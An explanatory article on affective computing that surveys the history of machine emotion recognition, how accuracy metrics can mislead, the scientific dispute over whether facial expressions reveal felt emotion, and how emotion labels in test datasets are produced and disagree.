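# AI communication and the limits of machine emotion recognition and storytelling

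## Emotion recognition and story generation in AI communication

Affective computing is the field that builds machines to detect, interpret or simulate human emotion. *Emotion Recognition and Generation* (Mobbs, Makris and Argyriou, 2025) lists uses that include self-service checkouts, where software estimates shoppers' satisfaction from their faces, and classrooms, where it scores students' engagement. Story generation is a related problem. A large language model, which is trained to predict text, can now answer an upset customer, guess the mood behind an email and draft a short story. These are separate abilities, and a system can have some of them without the others.

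### Origins

Rosalind Picard defined affective computing as computing that "relates to, arises from, or influences emotions" in *Affective Computing*, a 1995 technical report from the MIT Media Laboratory. She wrote that nobody can observe another person's emotional state directly, only what the person reveals, on purpose or not, through the face, the voice and the rest of the body. She therefore used "recognizing emotions" as shorthand for measuring behaviour that corresponds, with high probability, to some underlying emotion. She expected the measurements to work best when people express themselves deliberately.

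The idea met a good deal of ridicule. In *Affective Computing*, a memoir that shares its main title with the report, Picard (2010) recalled that a journal rejected her manifesto and that one reviewer thought it better suited to an in-flight magazine. She still renamed her research group after the new subject in August 1995 and published a book on it in 1997. The memoir appeared in the first issue of a journal that IEEE, the engineers' association, had founded for the field. By then Picard had also co-founded Affectiva, a company that made sensors developed in her laboratory, and she disclosed this commercial stake.

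In *Toward Multimodal Emotion Recognition and Generation with Large Language Models*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) divide the technical history since then into three periods. At first, engineers chose by hand what to measure, such as the distance between the lips or the pitch of the voice. Later, neural networks learned from examples which patterns to use. Both kinds of system could handle only the types of input and answers they were trained on, so a network built to sort faces into seven categories could do only that. Researchers have since moved to multimodal models, which are language models that also take images, audio or video as input. Users can ask these models in ordinary words about a face, a voice or a paragraph.

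### Five abilities

Suppose a customer on a video call complains that a refund is three weeks late, and smiles while saying so.

Software can detect the facial movements in a smile, and anyone can check the result against the video. The lip corners go up and the cheeks rise, which are action units 12 and 6 in the Facial Action Coding System, a catalogue of facial movements by the psychologists Paul Ekman and Wallace Friesen. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, of February 2025, concluding that a person is happy counts as emotion recognition, but observing that the person is smiling does not. The Act bans systems that infer emotions from bodily data at work and in education, except for medical or safety reasons. A call centre therefore generally breaks the ban if it tracks its employees' anger by voice, but not if it tracks its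 customers' anger.

A system can instead predict perceived emotion, which is what observers think the smiling person feels. A researcher might show the clip to ten people without sound and use the majority view as the label, or correct answer. If most of them choose "happy", a system that outputs "happy" is correct.

The customer may still be furious. Felt emotion is what a person experiences, and researchers usually measure it by asking them. Judged against the customer's own account, the output "happy" would now be wrong, even though the system and the clip haven't changed. Much of the confusion about accuracy comes from changing what the output is compared with.

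People can smile while they are frustrated. *Exploring Temporal Patterns in Classifying Frustrated and Delighted Smiles* (Hoque, McDuff and Picard, 2012) describes an experiment in which 27 graduate students evaluated a rigged web form. The form rejected the date, then demanded a longer personal statement, then presented nearly impossible CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to keep out bots. The students were also falsely told that 94.5% of earlier participants had finished within two minutes. When they then explained to a camera why they had failed, close to 90% of them smiled, despite reporting significant frustration. In a separate experiment, 15 employees of a large company recalled a frustrating experience and showed their frustration on request, and close to 90% of them did not smile.

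The two experiments compare spontaneous expressions, which arise in response to something, with posed ones, which people make on instruction. The groups were small and the students all came from one university, so the 90% figure is not an estimate of how often annoyed people smile in general. Hoque and colleagues suggest politeness or coping as reasons for the smiles, and psychologists still dispute how much a person's face shows what they feel. Still, even a much lower rate would be a serious problem for a machine that equates smiles with pleasure.

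Back on the call, the company's chatbot might reply that three weeks is a long time to wait for money and that it understands the frustration. Even if this reply seems perceptive, the system could have produced it from the customer's words alone, without processing the face. It need not have inferred anything about this customer in particular, since most people with a late refund are annoyed. A reply is judged by how the person who receives it responds, so a warm reply is poor evidence that a system can tell what someone feels. Software could also classify the anger correctly and then send a form letter.

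Writing a story that moves a reader means causing an emotion, rather than inferring one that a customer already feels. Wu and colleagues define emotion generation as producing content that expresses or evokes an intended emotion. In fiction, expressing an emotion is very different from evoking it, because a story can state on every page that its heroine is grieving and still leave the reader unmoved.

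### Categories and dimensions

Designers of an emotion recognition system must first decide which emotions it can output. Many datasets use the six categories associated with Ekman: anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise. Designers often add "neutral", and sometimes contempt. A scheme by the psychologist Joseph Mikels, common in work on how pictures affect viewers, includes amusement, awe, contentment and excitement, where Ekman's six have only happiness. The image collection EMOTIC uses 26 categories. Researchers have never agreed on the right number. Picard found writers proposing from two to twenty basic emotions, and took the practical view that computers should start with a few obvious ones.

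Emotion categories are easy to explain and count, but annotators must choose from a fixed list. Frustration is not among Ekman's six basic emotions, so an annotator who correctly recognizes it in the refund call still has to label the call as anger, or perhaps sadness.

The alternative is to place each state on continuous scales. The psychologist James Russell's circumplex model uses two of them: valence, from unpleasant to pleasant, and arousal, from deactivated to activated. Excitement and relaxation are both pleasant but differ greatly in arousal. A third scale, dominance, runs from submission to control. It helps distinguish anger from fear, which are both unpleasant and activated, because an angry person typically feels more in control than a frightened one. Our customer would score low on valence and fairly high on arousal, and their dominance score would depend on whether the refund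 still seems obtainable.

Describing emotions as categories is partly compatible with describing them as points in a space, since a category can be treated as a region of that space, and some datasets record both. Researchers mark a predicted category right or wrong, but for valence scores they measure how far each score is from its label, or how closely the system's scores and the labels rise and fall together.

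### From input to answer

A purpose-built classifier is a system trained only to sort faces, voices or other signals into emotion categories. For faces, Mobbs and colleagues describe a standard sequence. The software finds the face in the image and isolates it, locates landmarks such as the corners of the eyes and mouth, and extracts features, which are numbers describing shape and appearance. A final stage converts the features into one score $z_k$ for each category $k$, and usually turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax function:

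$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

With scores of 3 for happiness, 2 for neutral and 1 for anger, the probabilities are 67%, 24% and 9%, and the system outputs "happiness". In modern networks, a single trained model learns most of these stages together, directly from the pixels. Because the final probabilities must add up to one across the available categories, a classifier without a "frustration" category will divide the probability for a frustrated face among the others, sometimes giving one of them a very high share.

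Hoque and colleagues built an older and more transparent system to separate frustrated smiles from delighted ones. They used 34 smiles, 20 recorded while students struggled with the form and 14 while they watched a video of a laughing baby. Software scored the intensity of the smile from 0 to 100 in every frame. The researchers cut each smile into one-second pieces and computed four numbers per piece, including the average intensity and how steeply it was changing. They joined these numbers in order, compressed the result, and gave it to a support vector machine, an algorithm that looks for the best boundary between two groups of points.

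A classifier built to tell delighted smiles from frustrated ones labeled 92% of them correctly, including all the frustrated ones. Ten people who watched the same clips without sound got 69% right. Timing probably explains the difference, since some delighted smiles built up gradually and the slope over the whole smile was the classifier's most useful feature. But the classifier dates from 2012, and the test was tiny. The researchers trained it on all clips but one, tested it on the one left out, and repeated this for every clip, which they acknowledge can overstate a system's accuracy. Because the 34 clips came from at most 27 people, the training data for some test clips also included another smile by the same person.

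A multimodal model reaches its answer by a different route. Encoders turn the video frames and the sound into lists of numbers, and adapters convert these into the form in which the language model handles text. The user's question arrives as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model then computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, adds one token to the answer, and repeats the computation with the longer text. Wu and colleagues write the step as

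$$r_i = \arg\max_{r \in \mathcal{V}} \pi_\theta(r \mid Q, X, R_{<i})$$

where $Q$ is the question, $X$ the face, voice or other material, $R_{<i}$ the answer so far, $\mathcal{V}$ the vocabulary and $\pi_\theta$ the trained model. The formula picks the most probable token each time; many systems draw at random from the likelier ones instead.

The model's answer can be any text, such as one of six categories, a valence score, or a remark that the customer seems annoyed and is smiling out of politeness. The same process generates sympathetic replies, short stories and explanations. An explanation that follows a label is therefore also generated text, and it may not describe how the model arrived at the label.

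In *Multimodal Emotion Recognition with Large Language Models* (2026), Zhang, Wu and colleagues report a consensus that general-purpose multimodal models, when given no examples or special training, often do worse on emotion than on other multimodal tasks. According to the later survey by Wu and colleagues, methods based on language models have become competitive with specialised ones when given suitable prompting or further training.

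### What the scores mean

Take an invented test of 100 calls. The labels say that 80 customers were satisfied and 20 frustrated, and a system produces these results:

| | Output: satisfied | Output: frustrated | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label: satisfied | 76 | 4 | 80 |
| Label: frustrated | 12 | 8 | 20 |

Accuracy is the share of all answers that match the label, here 76 plus 8 out of 100, or 84%. That is only four percentage points higher than the 80% a program would score by always outputting "satisfied".

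The company presumably wants to find the frustrated customers. Precision is the share of the system's "frustrated" outputs that are correct: 8 of 12, or 67%. Recall is the share of frustrated customers that it finds: 8 of 20, or 40%. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the two:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

This gives an F1 of 0.50. F1 uses the harmonic mean because it stays close to the lower of precision and recall. For example, a program that flagged every call as frustrated would have perfect recall and 20% precision. The ordinary average of the two would be 0.60, while F1 would be 0.33.

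Papers often average F1 over the categories. The "satisfied" category has an F1 of 0.90, so the plain average is 0.70, while an average weighted by the number of calls is 0.82. The same answers can therefore be correctly reported as 84%, 0.82, 0.70 or 0.50.

Chance level, the score that guessing would earn, also depends on how the guesses are made. A guesser can pick a category at random or always choose the most common one. Hoque and colleagues report that their human judges scored below chance on frustrated smiles, with 54% correct against a chance level of 59%, the share of frustrated smiles among the clips. But the judges scored slightly above the 50% expected from a coin toss.

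Random guessing is correct 50% of the time with two equally common categories, 17% with six and 4% with 26. An accuracy of 60% is therefore poor with two categories but could be impressive with 26. Subtracting the chance level does not make the scores comparable, because the categories also determine what counts as a mistake. If a system labels an angry face "disgust", the answer is wrong on a six-category test but correct if the categories are merged into pleasant and unpleasant.

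Alongside the 92% on two categories, the smile study reports a best accuracy of 48% on three (frustration, delight and neutral) for spontaneous behaviour, where always choosing the most common category would have scored 38%. The 92% and 48% can't be meaningfully compared, because the clips and features differed as well as the categories. A fairer comparison for the 48% is the paper's experiment on posed expressions, where the best accuracy was 88% with the same three categories and the same set of classifiers. Different people took part in the two experiments, which may account for some of the gap, but all five classifiers did markedly worse on spontaneous expressions.

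## Whether a face shows what a person feels

Suppose the software on the refund call detects the customer's smile correctly and outputs "happy". If that word describes felt emotion, the output rests on five premises:

1. Measurement: the customer's face made the movements of a smile.
2. Reliability: happy people usually smile.
3. Specificity: people who aren't happy rarely smile.
4. Generality: reliability and specificity hold for this customer on this call, as well as for the people psychologists have studied.
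5. Validity: the psychologists who studied smiles could tell which of their participants were happy.

Better software can improve the measurement. The other four premises are about people, and no software can make them true.

### The 2019 review

Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues (2019), in *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, checked these premises against almost a century of research. The Association for Psychological Science had commissioned the review from five scientists with different theories of emotion. The lead author, Lisa Feldman Barrett, recalls in an account published by the ACLU of Massachusetts that they doubted they could agree. The review was planned for a few months but took two years. One of the five wrote, in an essay that Bownds (2024) reposted, that the work involved more than a thousand papers and almost a hundred videoconferences.

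The reviewers tested what they call the common view, that each of Ekman's six emotions has a facial configuration consistent enough to diagnose it, such as a scowl for anger or a wide-eyed gasp for fear. Many experiments test only whether people scowl in anger more often than chance would predict. The reviewers considered this necessary but far from sufficient, since a movement can occur more often than chance predicts and still be absent most of the time. They graded reliability on a scale adapted from the psychologists Jonathan Haidt and Dacher Keltner, on which 70% or more counts as strong evidence, 40% to 69% as moderate, and 20% to 39% as weak. These cut-offs are a convention first proposed for studies of how observers label faces.

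For spontaneous expressions, the grade was weak. The main evidence was a meta-analysis, a statistical pooling of many experiments, by the psychologists Durán and Fernández-Dols. In a typical experiment, researchers show people something meant to provoke an emotion, ask what they feel and record their faces. Across 47 studies with 3,599 participants, the predicted expression appeared in 19% of emotional episodes on average, ranging from 15% to 25% depending on the emotion. In studies that reported a correlation between the expression and the emotion, it averaged 0.32. *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states* (Le Mau, Hoemann and colleagues, 2021) reports that a later version of the meta-analysis, covering 76 studies and 4,487 participants, found almost the same averages, 22% and 0.31.

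The review's best-known figure, as Le Mau and colleagues cite it, is that people scowl in only about 30% of cases of anger. Barrett put it at about 25% in the Association for Psychological Science's press release *Weaknesses in Emotion-Expression Research Outlined in New Report*. All these figures are weak on the reviewers' scale, and they may overstate the support for the common view. An early version of the meta-analysis counted partial expressions, such as a single predicted movement, as well as complete ones, and the complete expressions scored lower still.

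Specificity was harder to grade. Most studies don't report how often an expression appears when the emotion is absent, so the reviewers entered "unknown" for nearly every group of adults whose expressions they examined. They did find clear individual failures. The Duchenne smile, which raises the cheeks as well as the lip corners, is reputed to be the sign of real happiness, but people can produce it at will. In two field studies of judo fighters who had just won a match, only 8 of 55 and 25 of 119 made one. Interacting with an audience predicted the smile better than the fighters' reported happiness did.

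When Barrett and colleagues looked at generality, they found no study that measured spontaneous facial movements during emotion in a small, remote society. Infants have been studied more, and they make a useful test because they can't yet mask what they feel. In one experiment, babies scowled when researchers gave them a cookie and then took it away. The researchers first interpreted the scowl as anger, but years later members of the same team concluded that such movements went with distress in general.

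Everyone in this debate faces a problem of validity, because a researcher who wants to find out whether scowls go with anger must already know who is angry. No bodily measurement settles that. Blood pressure, for example, can rise, fall or stay the same in anger. Researchers therefore mostly rely on what people report, or assume that a sad film made its viewers sad. A wrong assumption could also make the common view look weaker than it is. If some viewers were only bored, their blank faces would wrongly count as evidence that sadness does not reliably show on the face.

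The reviewers found that people smile when happy and scowl when angry more often than chance would predict. But they wrote that "it is not possible to confidently infer happiness from just a smile". They described existing products as detectors of facial movements.

### What a scowl is worth

The 30% figure is about angry people: it gives the share of them who scowl. Software needs the reverse, the share of scowling people who are angry. Bayes' rule converts one into the other, but it needs two more numbers. Suppose that 5% of people who are not angry scowl anyway, and that 5% of people are angry at any given moment. Both figures are illustrative. With $A$ for anger and $S$ for a scowl,

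$$P(A \mid S) = \frac{P(S \mid A)\,P(A)}{P(S \mid A)\,P(A) + P(S \mid \text{not } A)\,P(\text{not } A)} = \frac{0.30 \times 0.05}{0.30 \times 0.05 + 0.05 \times 0.95} = 0.24$$

At these rates, a crowd of 2,000 would include 100 angry people, 30 of whom scowl. Of the 1,900 others, 95 would also scowl, for example because they are concentrating or have a stomach ache. Only 30 of the 125 scowling people would be angry, so a program that labels every scowl "angry" would be wrong about three times in four.

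The scowl is still evidence, since it raises the probability of anger from 5% to 24%. How far it raises it depends on the setting. The table keeps the 30% fixed and varies the two invented figures:

| Setting | Share angry | Scowling among the rest | Angry, given a scowl | Angry, given no scowl |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Street | 5% | 5% | 24% | 4% |
| Complaints desk | 50% | 5% | 86% | 42% |
| Exam hall | 5% | 30% | 5% | 5% |

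At the complaints desk, the same scowl is a good sign of anger, mostly because so many people there are angry. A person who isn't scowling there is more likely to be angry than a person scowling on the street. In the exam hall, people who aren't angry scowl over hard questions as often as angry people scowl, so a scowl there doesn't help show whether someone is angry.

The formula also suggests that false alarms matter more than misses when an emotion is rare, so the 30% reliability figure is not the most damaging number. If every angry person on the street scowled, a scowl would still mean anger only 51% of the time. If reliability stayed at 30% but only 1% of the others scowled, a scowl would mean anger 61% of the time. Most of the studies in the review did not report the rate of false alarms.

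### Professional actors

Laboratory experiments usually provoke the most typical instance of each emotion, which leaves little room for variety. Le Mau and colleagues looked for variety in two books by the photographer Howard Schatz, who gave professional actors short scenarios and photographed the faces they made. One actor played a biker who leaves a bar just as a Porsche reverses into his Harley.

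A group of 839 participants read the scenarios without the photographs and rated how far each one evoked 13 emotions. Three experts coded the facial movements in 604 photographs by hand, having found that software systematically got some movements wrong. The researchers then scored how well each pose matched the configuration that earlier research had proposed for the scenario's main emotion:

$$m = \frac{2 \times \text{action units in both}}{\text{action units in the pose} + \text{action units in the proposed configuration}}$$

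A pose with a lowered brow, tightened eyelids and parted lips shares two action units, the brow and the eyelids, with one proposed four-unit configuration for anger. The pose therefore scores 4/7, or 0.57, which falls within the range the researchers counted as moderate (0.4 to 0.7).

For nine of the 13 emotions, the median score was below 0.4. It was 0.50 for happiness, 0.44 for fear and surprise, and 0.63 for awe, though only two scenarios fell into the awe category. The actors scowled in about 30% of the anger scenarios, and about half of all their scowls came in anger scenarios. Le Mau and colleagues report a false positive rate of 50%, by which they mean the share of scowls that did not go with anger. This is a different quantity from the 5% in the Bayes example, and it depends on how many anger scenarios there were. Anger was the main emotion in 128 of the 604 scenarios, or 21%. Seeing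 a scowl therefore raised the probability of anger from about 21% to about 50%, which makes a scowl useful evidence of anger but far from conclusive.

In the 444 scenarios with the most intense emotion, the poses matched the standard facial configurations no better, and those configurations appeared more often with the wrong emotion. These scenarios also tended to mix several emotions, which may explain part of the result.

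Two further groups rated the photographs, one seeing only the faces and the other seeing each face with its scenario. Ratings of the face and scenario together had a median correlation of 0.84 with ratings of the scenario alone and 0.66 with ratings of the face alone. Observers evidently used the face but relied more on the scenario. Anger was the only emotion for which the face mattered more.

In Northeastern University's *You can't determine emotion from someone's facial movements*, Barrett explains why actors are a fair test of whether scowls evolved to communicate anger. If scowls did, famous actors should scowl when they portray anger, and only then. But nobody knows whether the actors felt anything, and a photographer putting together a book has reasons to prefer variety. The study is good evidence that skilled people can convey anger without scowling, but weaker evidence about what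 faces do when people are really angry.

### The Hadza

If facial expressions evolved as signals, the ability to read them should have evolved too, and people everywhere should give the standard faces the same meaning. Three papers published between 1969 and 1971 reported tests of this in four small societies in Melanesia and Southeast Asia. In all three, participants had to match a face to a word or a short story from a small set, a task that people can often solve by elimination.

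*Emotion Perception in Hadza Hunter-Gatherers* (Gendron, Hoemann and colleagues, 2020) reports research with the Hadza of northern Tanzania, who hunt and gather most of their food and live in small camps. In the first study, 43 Hadza and 45 Americans looked at six posed faces and described each in their own words. The Americans gave the expected emotion 73% of the time and the Hadza 24%. About two thirds of the Hadza called the scowl angry, but some used the same word for the wrinkled nose, the gasp and the pout. Only 7% of the Hadza saw fear in the face meant to show it. The Hadza often described an action instead of naming an emotion. For example, 42% said the pouting person was crying.

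In the second study, participants heard a story about an emotional event and chose between two faces. 90% of the Hadza beat chance when one face was pleasant and the other unpleasant, compared with 58% when the faces were equally pleasant and equally activated, so that only the specific emotion could separate them. This fits the idea that people everywhere can see whether a face looks pleasant, and that finer distinctions depend more on culture. But on average the Hadza beat chance even in the hardest condition, so they and the Americans seem to share something beyond the distinction between pleasant and unpleasant.

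Language may explain part of the gap in the first study. Gendron and colleagues counted only 21 clear terms for mental states in a Hadza dictionary, and people who seldom talk about inner states may still notice them. Both studies also tested only how people perceive emotion, not what Hadza people's faces do when they are angry. The results are therefore evidence against the idea that people everywhere read faces the same way, but they don't show how reliably angry people scowl.

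### Basic emotion theory

The main opposing account is Paul Ekman's. According to *From seeing to showing*, Darwin treated facial expression as an adaptation for communication, and Ekman used cross-cultural research to argue that people everywhere recognize the expressions of a few basic emotions, which combine into more complex ones.

Under the theory, each emotion has a typical facial configuration, such as a scowl for anger, and departures from it have other causes, such as cultural norms about what to show, deliberate suppression or measurement error. On this account, the students who smiled about the rigged web form were covering up their frustration. Barrett and other critics think the variation is part of the emotion itself, because people fit their movements to the situation. In their view, anger at a boss and anger at a jammed door call for different facial expressions, and neither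 is a distorted version of a standard one.

Appraisal theories offer a third view. *Dynamic Facial Expression of Emotion and Observer Inference* (Scherer, Ellgring and colleagues, 2019) describes facial movements as the direct product of particular judgements about an event. A lowered brow might then reflect the judgement that something is in the way, which an angry person and a person doing hard sums could both make.

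The best support for basic emotion theory comes from posed faces. In one study, students in China, India, Japan, Korea and the United States posed the faces they believed they made for 22 emotions. In another, students in Canada and Gabon did the same for ten. Barrett and colleagues grade the evidence for a shared pose as moderate to strong for anger, fear and surprise. Ekman filmed nine Fore people in Papua New Guinea as they posed a face for each of several stories. American students who saw the films picked the intended emotion 73% of the time for happiness, 51% for anger and 18% for fear, which was no better than guessing. People in very different places evidently share some beliefs about what an angry face looks like, but the spontaneous faces in the meta-analysis matched those beliefs much less well than the posed ones did.

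Supporters of the theory also dispute how to read the meta-analysis. Witkower, Rule and Tracy replied to Durán and Fernández-Dols in 2023 with a comment titled "Emotions do reliably co-occur with predicted facial signals". Some of this disagreement may be about the word "reliably". A correlation of 0.31 across 76 studies is very unlikely to be due to chance, but it is much too weak to tell an employer what one employee feels.

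For software, it hardly matters which side is right about the causes. If a customer hides anger out of politeness, the camera records a polite face. To tell when people are masking their feelings, the software would again need information about the situation.

### Twelve dimensions of expression

*How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* (Cowen, Brooks and colleagues, 2024) has the largest data set on the more optimistic side. Its lead author works at Hume AI, which builds software for measuring emotional expression, and its co-authors include Dacher Keltner, whose scale the 2019 reviewers adapted. The researchers looked for patterns in the data instead of starting with the six standard faces.

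Participants, mostly in North America, Europe and Japan, filmed themselves with webcams while watching short videos of events such as births, accidents and practical jokes. They chose from 34 emotions to describe what they felt. The study collected 45,231 recorded reactions to 2,185 videos. Human raters labeled the emotions they saw in every two seconds of footage, and a neural network built for the task also scored the footage. The network was based on FaceNet, a face-recognition design. A statistical model then used the labels and scores to predict the average feeling that people reported for each video. The study did not test multimodal language models.

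The reports contained at least 21 distinct patterns of feeling that English and Japanese speakers shared. Faces predicted at least 12 of them, including amusement, disgust, confusion and boredom, so six categories leave out much of what faces convey. However, sadness and anger merged into a single dimension, as did fear and anxiety.

How well the prediction worked depended on how many faces went into it. With one person's reaction per video, predicted and reported feelings correlated at 0.26 in the United States and 0.14 in Japan. With the reactions of many people averaged, the estimates rose to 0.70 and 0.80. Averaging helps because individual quirks cancel out. If one reaction captures a share $v_1$ of the systematic variation in a country's average expression, then $N$ reactions capture

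$$v_N = \frac{N v_1}{N v_1 + (1 - v_1)}$$

In the United States, $v_1$ was 14.5%, so 20 viewers capture 77%. In Japan, it was 3.1%, so 20 viewers capture 39%. A film studio can watch 20 faces to learn whether a scene is funny, but a call centre has only one face from which to learn how a customer feels.

In the same study, a model trained on American faces failed on Japanese ones, with a correlation of 0.01. After the researchers rescaled the expressions in each country to the same average and spread, the correlation rose to 0.67. This suggests that the two countries differed mostly in how intensely people moved their faces, and much less in what the movements meant. The result is evidence against the view that each culture has its own code, although the Japanese data came from only 61 people and nobody from a small, remote society took part.

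Reliability is harder to judge because the instructions told participants to use their faces expressively, so that others could understand their feelings. Cowen and colleagues acknowledge that this makes it hard to call the reactions spontaneous. People who are trying to be polite, or who have forgotten the camera, may well show less.

### What remains in dispute

Hardly anyone in this debate now defends a one-to-one match between emotions and faces. Cowen and colleagues write that their results do not support treating facial movements as diagnostic of an underlying state, and Barrett agrees. They disagree about what the variation consists of. The essay that Bownds reposted links the variation to the person's situation and argues that systems trained on stereotypes will fail in real life, however large the data set. Cowen's network is not clearly one of these systems, since it learned from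 ratings of 247,292 YouTube clips rather than from the six standard poses. Even so, single faces remained weak evidence in that study.

It is still unclear how well a person's face reflects what they feel. The correlations of 0.26 and 0.14 compare one person's face with the average viewer's feelings, which may differ from that person's own. When Cowen and colleagues compared people's faces with their own reports, about 70% of what the faces explained about those reports was specific to the individual. This suggests that faces carry information about individual feelings. The researchers could not estimate how much, because they don't know how consistently people report their emotions.

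Better data on this would have to come from studies of how people produce expressions, but *From seeing to showing* reports that the field has long put more effort into how people perceive them. Some evolutionary theorists no longer expect every emotion to have its own facial expression. *A multi-level framework for the functions of emotions and their expressions* argues that an emotion can be an adaptation without having a universal expression, because showing it to others sometimes does more harm than good. Its examples of emotions that seem to have no distinctive facial expression include jealousy, envy and regret, while pride and shame show in the body. If that is right, a jealous person's face has no distinctive expression for a camera to detect.

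## What the emotion labels in test data record

Researchers who build a test for emotion recognition software must give every item a label, even if psychologists leave open how much of a feeling shows on the face. They usually get the labels by asking people, so a system's score depends on whom they asked, what they asked, and which items they threw away.

### From search term to label

*Building a Large Scale Dataset for Image Emotion Recognition* (You, Luo and colleagues, 2016) describes FI, a collection of photographs from Flickr and Instagram. The researchers searched both sites for the eight emotion words in Mikels's scheme, collected more than three million images, and gave each image its search word as a provisional label. After deleting duplicates and images tagged with two different emotions, they drew 90,000 images and showed each one to five workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a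 marketplace for small paid tasks.

The researchers had first tried making people choose one of the eight emotions, but even members of their own group found this hard, so they switched to an easier task. A worker saw one image with one emotion and answered yes or no to a question such as "Do you feel anger seeing this image?" An image stayed in the dataset if at least three of the five workers said yes. Only 23,308 images (25.9%) did. The share was 49% for contentment and 8% for fear.

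In other datasets, annotators more often choose from the whole list of emotions. The most common answer becomes the label, and items are often removed when no answer is clearly the most common.

A vote among five people is imprecise. If 40% of all viewers would say yes to an image, five randomly chosen viewers will still produce three or more yeses 32% of the time, so some images enter the test data with a label that most people would reject.

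### The discarded items

Removing doubtful items makes sense for training, since a system learns little from labels that are close to random. It is riskier in a test. Imagine a system that is right on 90% of the images FI kept and on 50% of the rest. Its published accuracy would be 90%, but over all the candidates it would be

$$0.259 \times 0.90 + 0.741 \times 0.50 = 0.60$$

The 50% figure is invented, and the real one would be hard to measure because the rejected images have no agreed label. Some may clearly evoke an emotion other than the one searched for, and others may evoke little emotion.

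Emozionalmente, a dataset of Italian speech, includes every clip whether or not listeners agreed on its emotion, so the two groups can be compared. Its 431 speakers acted seven emotions on request, and five listeners judged each of the 6,902 clips. All five agreed on 26% of them. In *Label Authority in Speech Emotion Recognition*, Giordano, Giacomelli and colleagues (2026) trained small classifiers to predict the listeners' most common answer, using features from three speech models (XLS-R 300M, HuBERT Large and WavLM Large). The classifiers were right on 92.3% of the unanimous test clips, 48.4% of those with a tied vote, and 44.0% of those where the winning emotion had only two votes.

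Part of that drop comes from how the labels were assigned. When emotions tied, a fixed rule decided which one became the label. A classifier that always picks one of two tied emotions will be right only about half the time unless it has learned the rule.

### Whose emotion it is

A recording can have several correct labels. Emozionalmente labels each clip with both the emotion the speaker was told to act and the emotion listeners heard. Individual listeners named the intended emotion 66% of the time, and the most common answer among a clip's five listeners matched it for 79% of clips. Neither label records what the speaker felt, which may have been something else because the speaker was acting.

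*AICA-Bench* (2026), a collection of nine image datasets, separates those that label the emotion a picture expresses from those that label the emotion it evokes in the viewer. A photograph of a gloating thief might express amusement and evoke anger. FI asked workers about their own feelings, so its labels are meant to record evoked emotion.

Most labels for faces, voices and conversations record the emotion observers perceived. El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost (2026) report in *What You Feel Is Not What They See* that large speech collections typically have only observers' labels. They knew of just two audio datasets in which speakers had rated their own emotions on continuous scales. Self-ratings are rarer partly because they cost more. For *CAREBench* (2026), a test of emotion understanding in text, each first-person annotation cost £4.20 and each observer's cost £1.68.

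Physiological datasets are the main exception, because an observer can't see sadness in a heartbeat trace. Researchers instead take the label either from the participant's report or, as Wu and colleagues note, from the stimulus. When they use the stimulus, they label a viewer of a sad film as sad even if the viewer was only bored.

El-Tawil and colleagues measured how far observers and speakers disagree, using the concordance correlation coefficient:

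$$\text{CCC} = \frac{2\,\text{cov}(a, b)}{\text{var}(a) + \text{var}(b) + (\bar{a} - \bar{b})^2}$$

Here $a$ and $b$ are two sets of ratings with averages $\bar{a}$ and $\bar{b}$. The variance, var, measures how much each set varies, and the covariance, cov, measures how much the two vary together. Identical ratings score 1. Unlike an ordinary correlation, the coefficient falls if one set is consistently higher than the other. In MuSE, a dataset of unscripted monologues, speakers rated themselves after each monologue. Their ratings and the observers' average ratings had a concordance of 0.35 for valence and −0.18 for arousal.

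The corresponding figures for IEMOCAP, a dataset of acted conversations, were 0.78 and 0.56. But the actors rated themselves after watching their own recordings, which made them partly observers too. This method may partly explain the higher agreement.

Observers also missed much of what people reported in customer-service chats, which are closer to the refund call. *A Customer Journey in the Land of Oz* (2025) reports agreement of about 0.21 between participants' own labels and those of outside annotators, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

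In *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (2025), Li, Zhou and colleagues had 123 Americans label 729 of their own social media posts from a list of 28 categories, including neutral. Outside readers who shared the poster's age group, gender and race reached an average F1 of 0.32 against the poster's labels, and readers who differed on at least two of these reached 0.28. Five language models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, reached 0.40. The posters had marked the emotions they believed each post expressed, which may not be everything they felt when writing it.

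A system trained on observers' labels can predict observers' ratings well but be nearly useless for predicting speakers' own ratings. El-Tawil and colleagues trained WavLM on observers' ratings of podcasts. Its arousal scores for the MuSE dataset had a concordance of 0.48 with the observers' ratings and 0.03 with the speakers' own.

### Agreement in IEMOCAP

IEMOCAP contains about 12 hours of scripted and improvised dialogue by ten actors. Several annotators chose a category for each utterance, and the majority choice became the label. Researchers then commonly drop surprise, fear and "other" as too rare, leaving 7,433 of 10,086 utterances.

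Hu and Choi (2026), in *Beyond Text*, measured the annotators' agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which compares observed disagreement $D_o$ with the disagreement $D_e$ expected by chance:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

For the emotion categories, alpha was 0.279. If annotators used six categories equally often, two annotators would disagree 83% of the time by chance, and at this alpha they would agree on about 40% of utterances.

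New annotators do not agree any more closely. In *Exposing Weaknesses in Emotion Recognition in Conversations*, Ben Khalifa, Bezançon and colleagues (2026) had four people relabel samples from IEMOCAP and three other dialogue datasets, and counted the original label as a fifth opinion. Average agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, which also corrects for chance, was 0.27 for IEMOCAP and ranged from 0.14 to 0.43 across the four datasets. At least four of the five opinions matched in only 35% of cases, most of them neutral lines. The researchers made sure that every emotion appeared in their samples, which would have lowered the agreement if it gave rare emotions more than their usual share.

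Low agreement limits how well a system can score, but the limit is higher than the 40% suggests. A majority vote is more stable than any one annotator's label, as the Italian clips showed, and a system can also learn the annotators' habits. In Hu and Choi's tests, LLaMA-2-7B, a small model from 2023, reached a weighted F1 of 0.73 after training on IEMOCAP's labels. The much newer GPT-5-mini reached only 0.60 with a few examples in its prompt, and it classed 47% of the angry utterances as frustrated. The line between anger and frustration is partly a convention of the dataset, and GPT-5-mini had only those few examples to learn it from.

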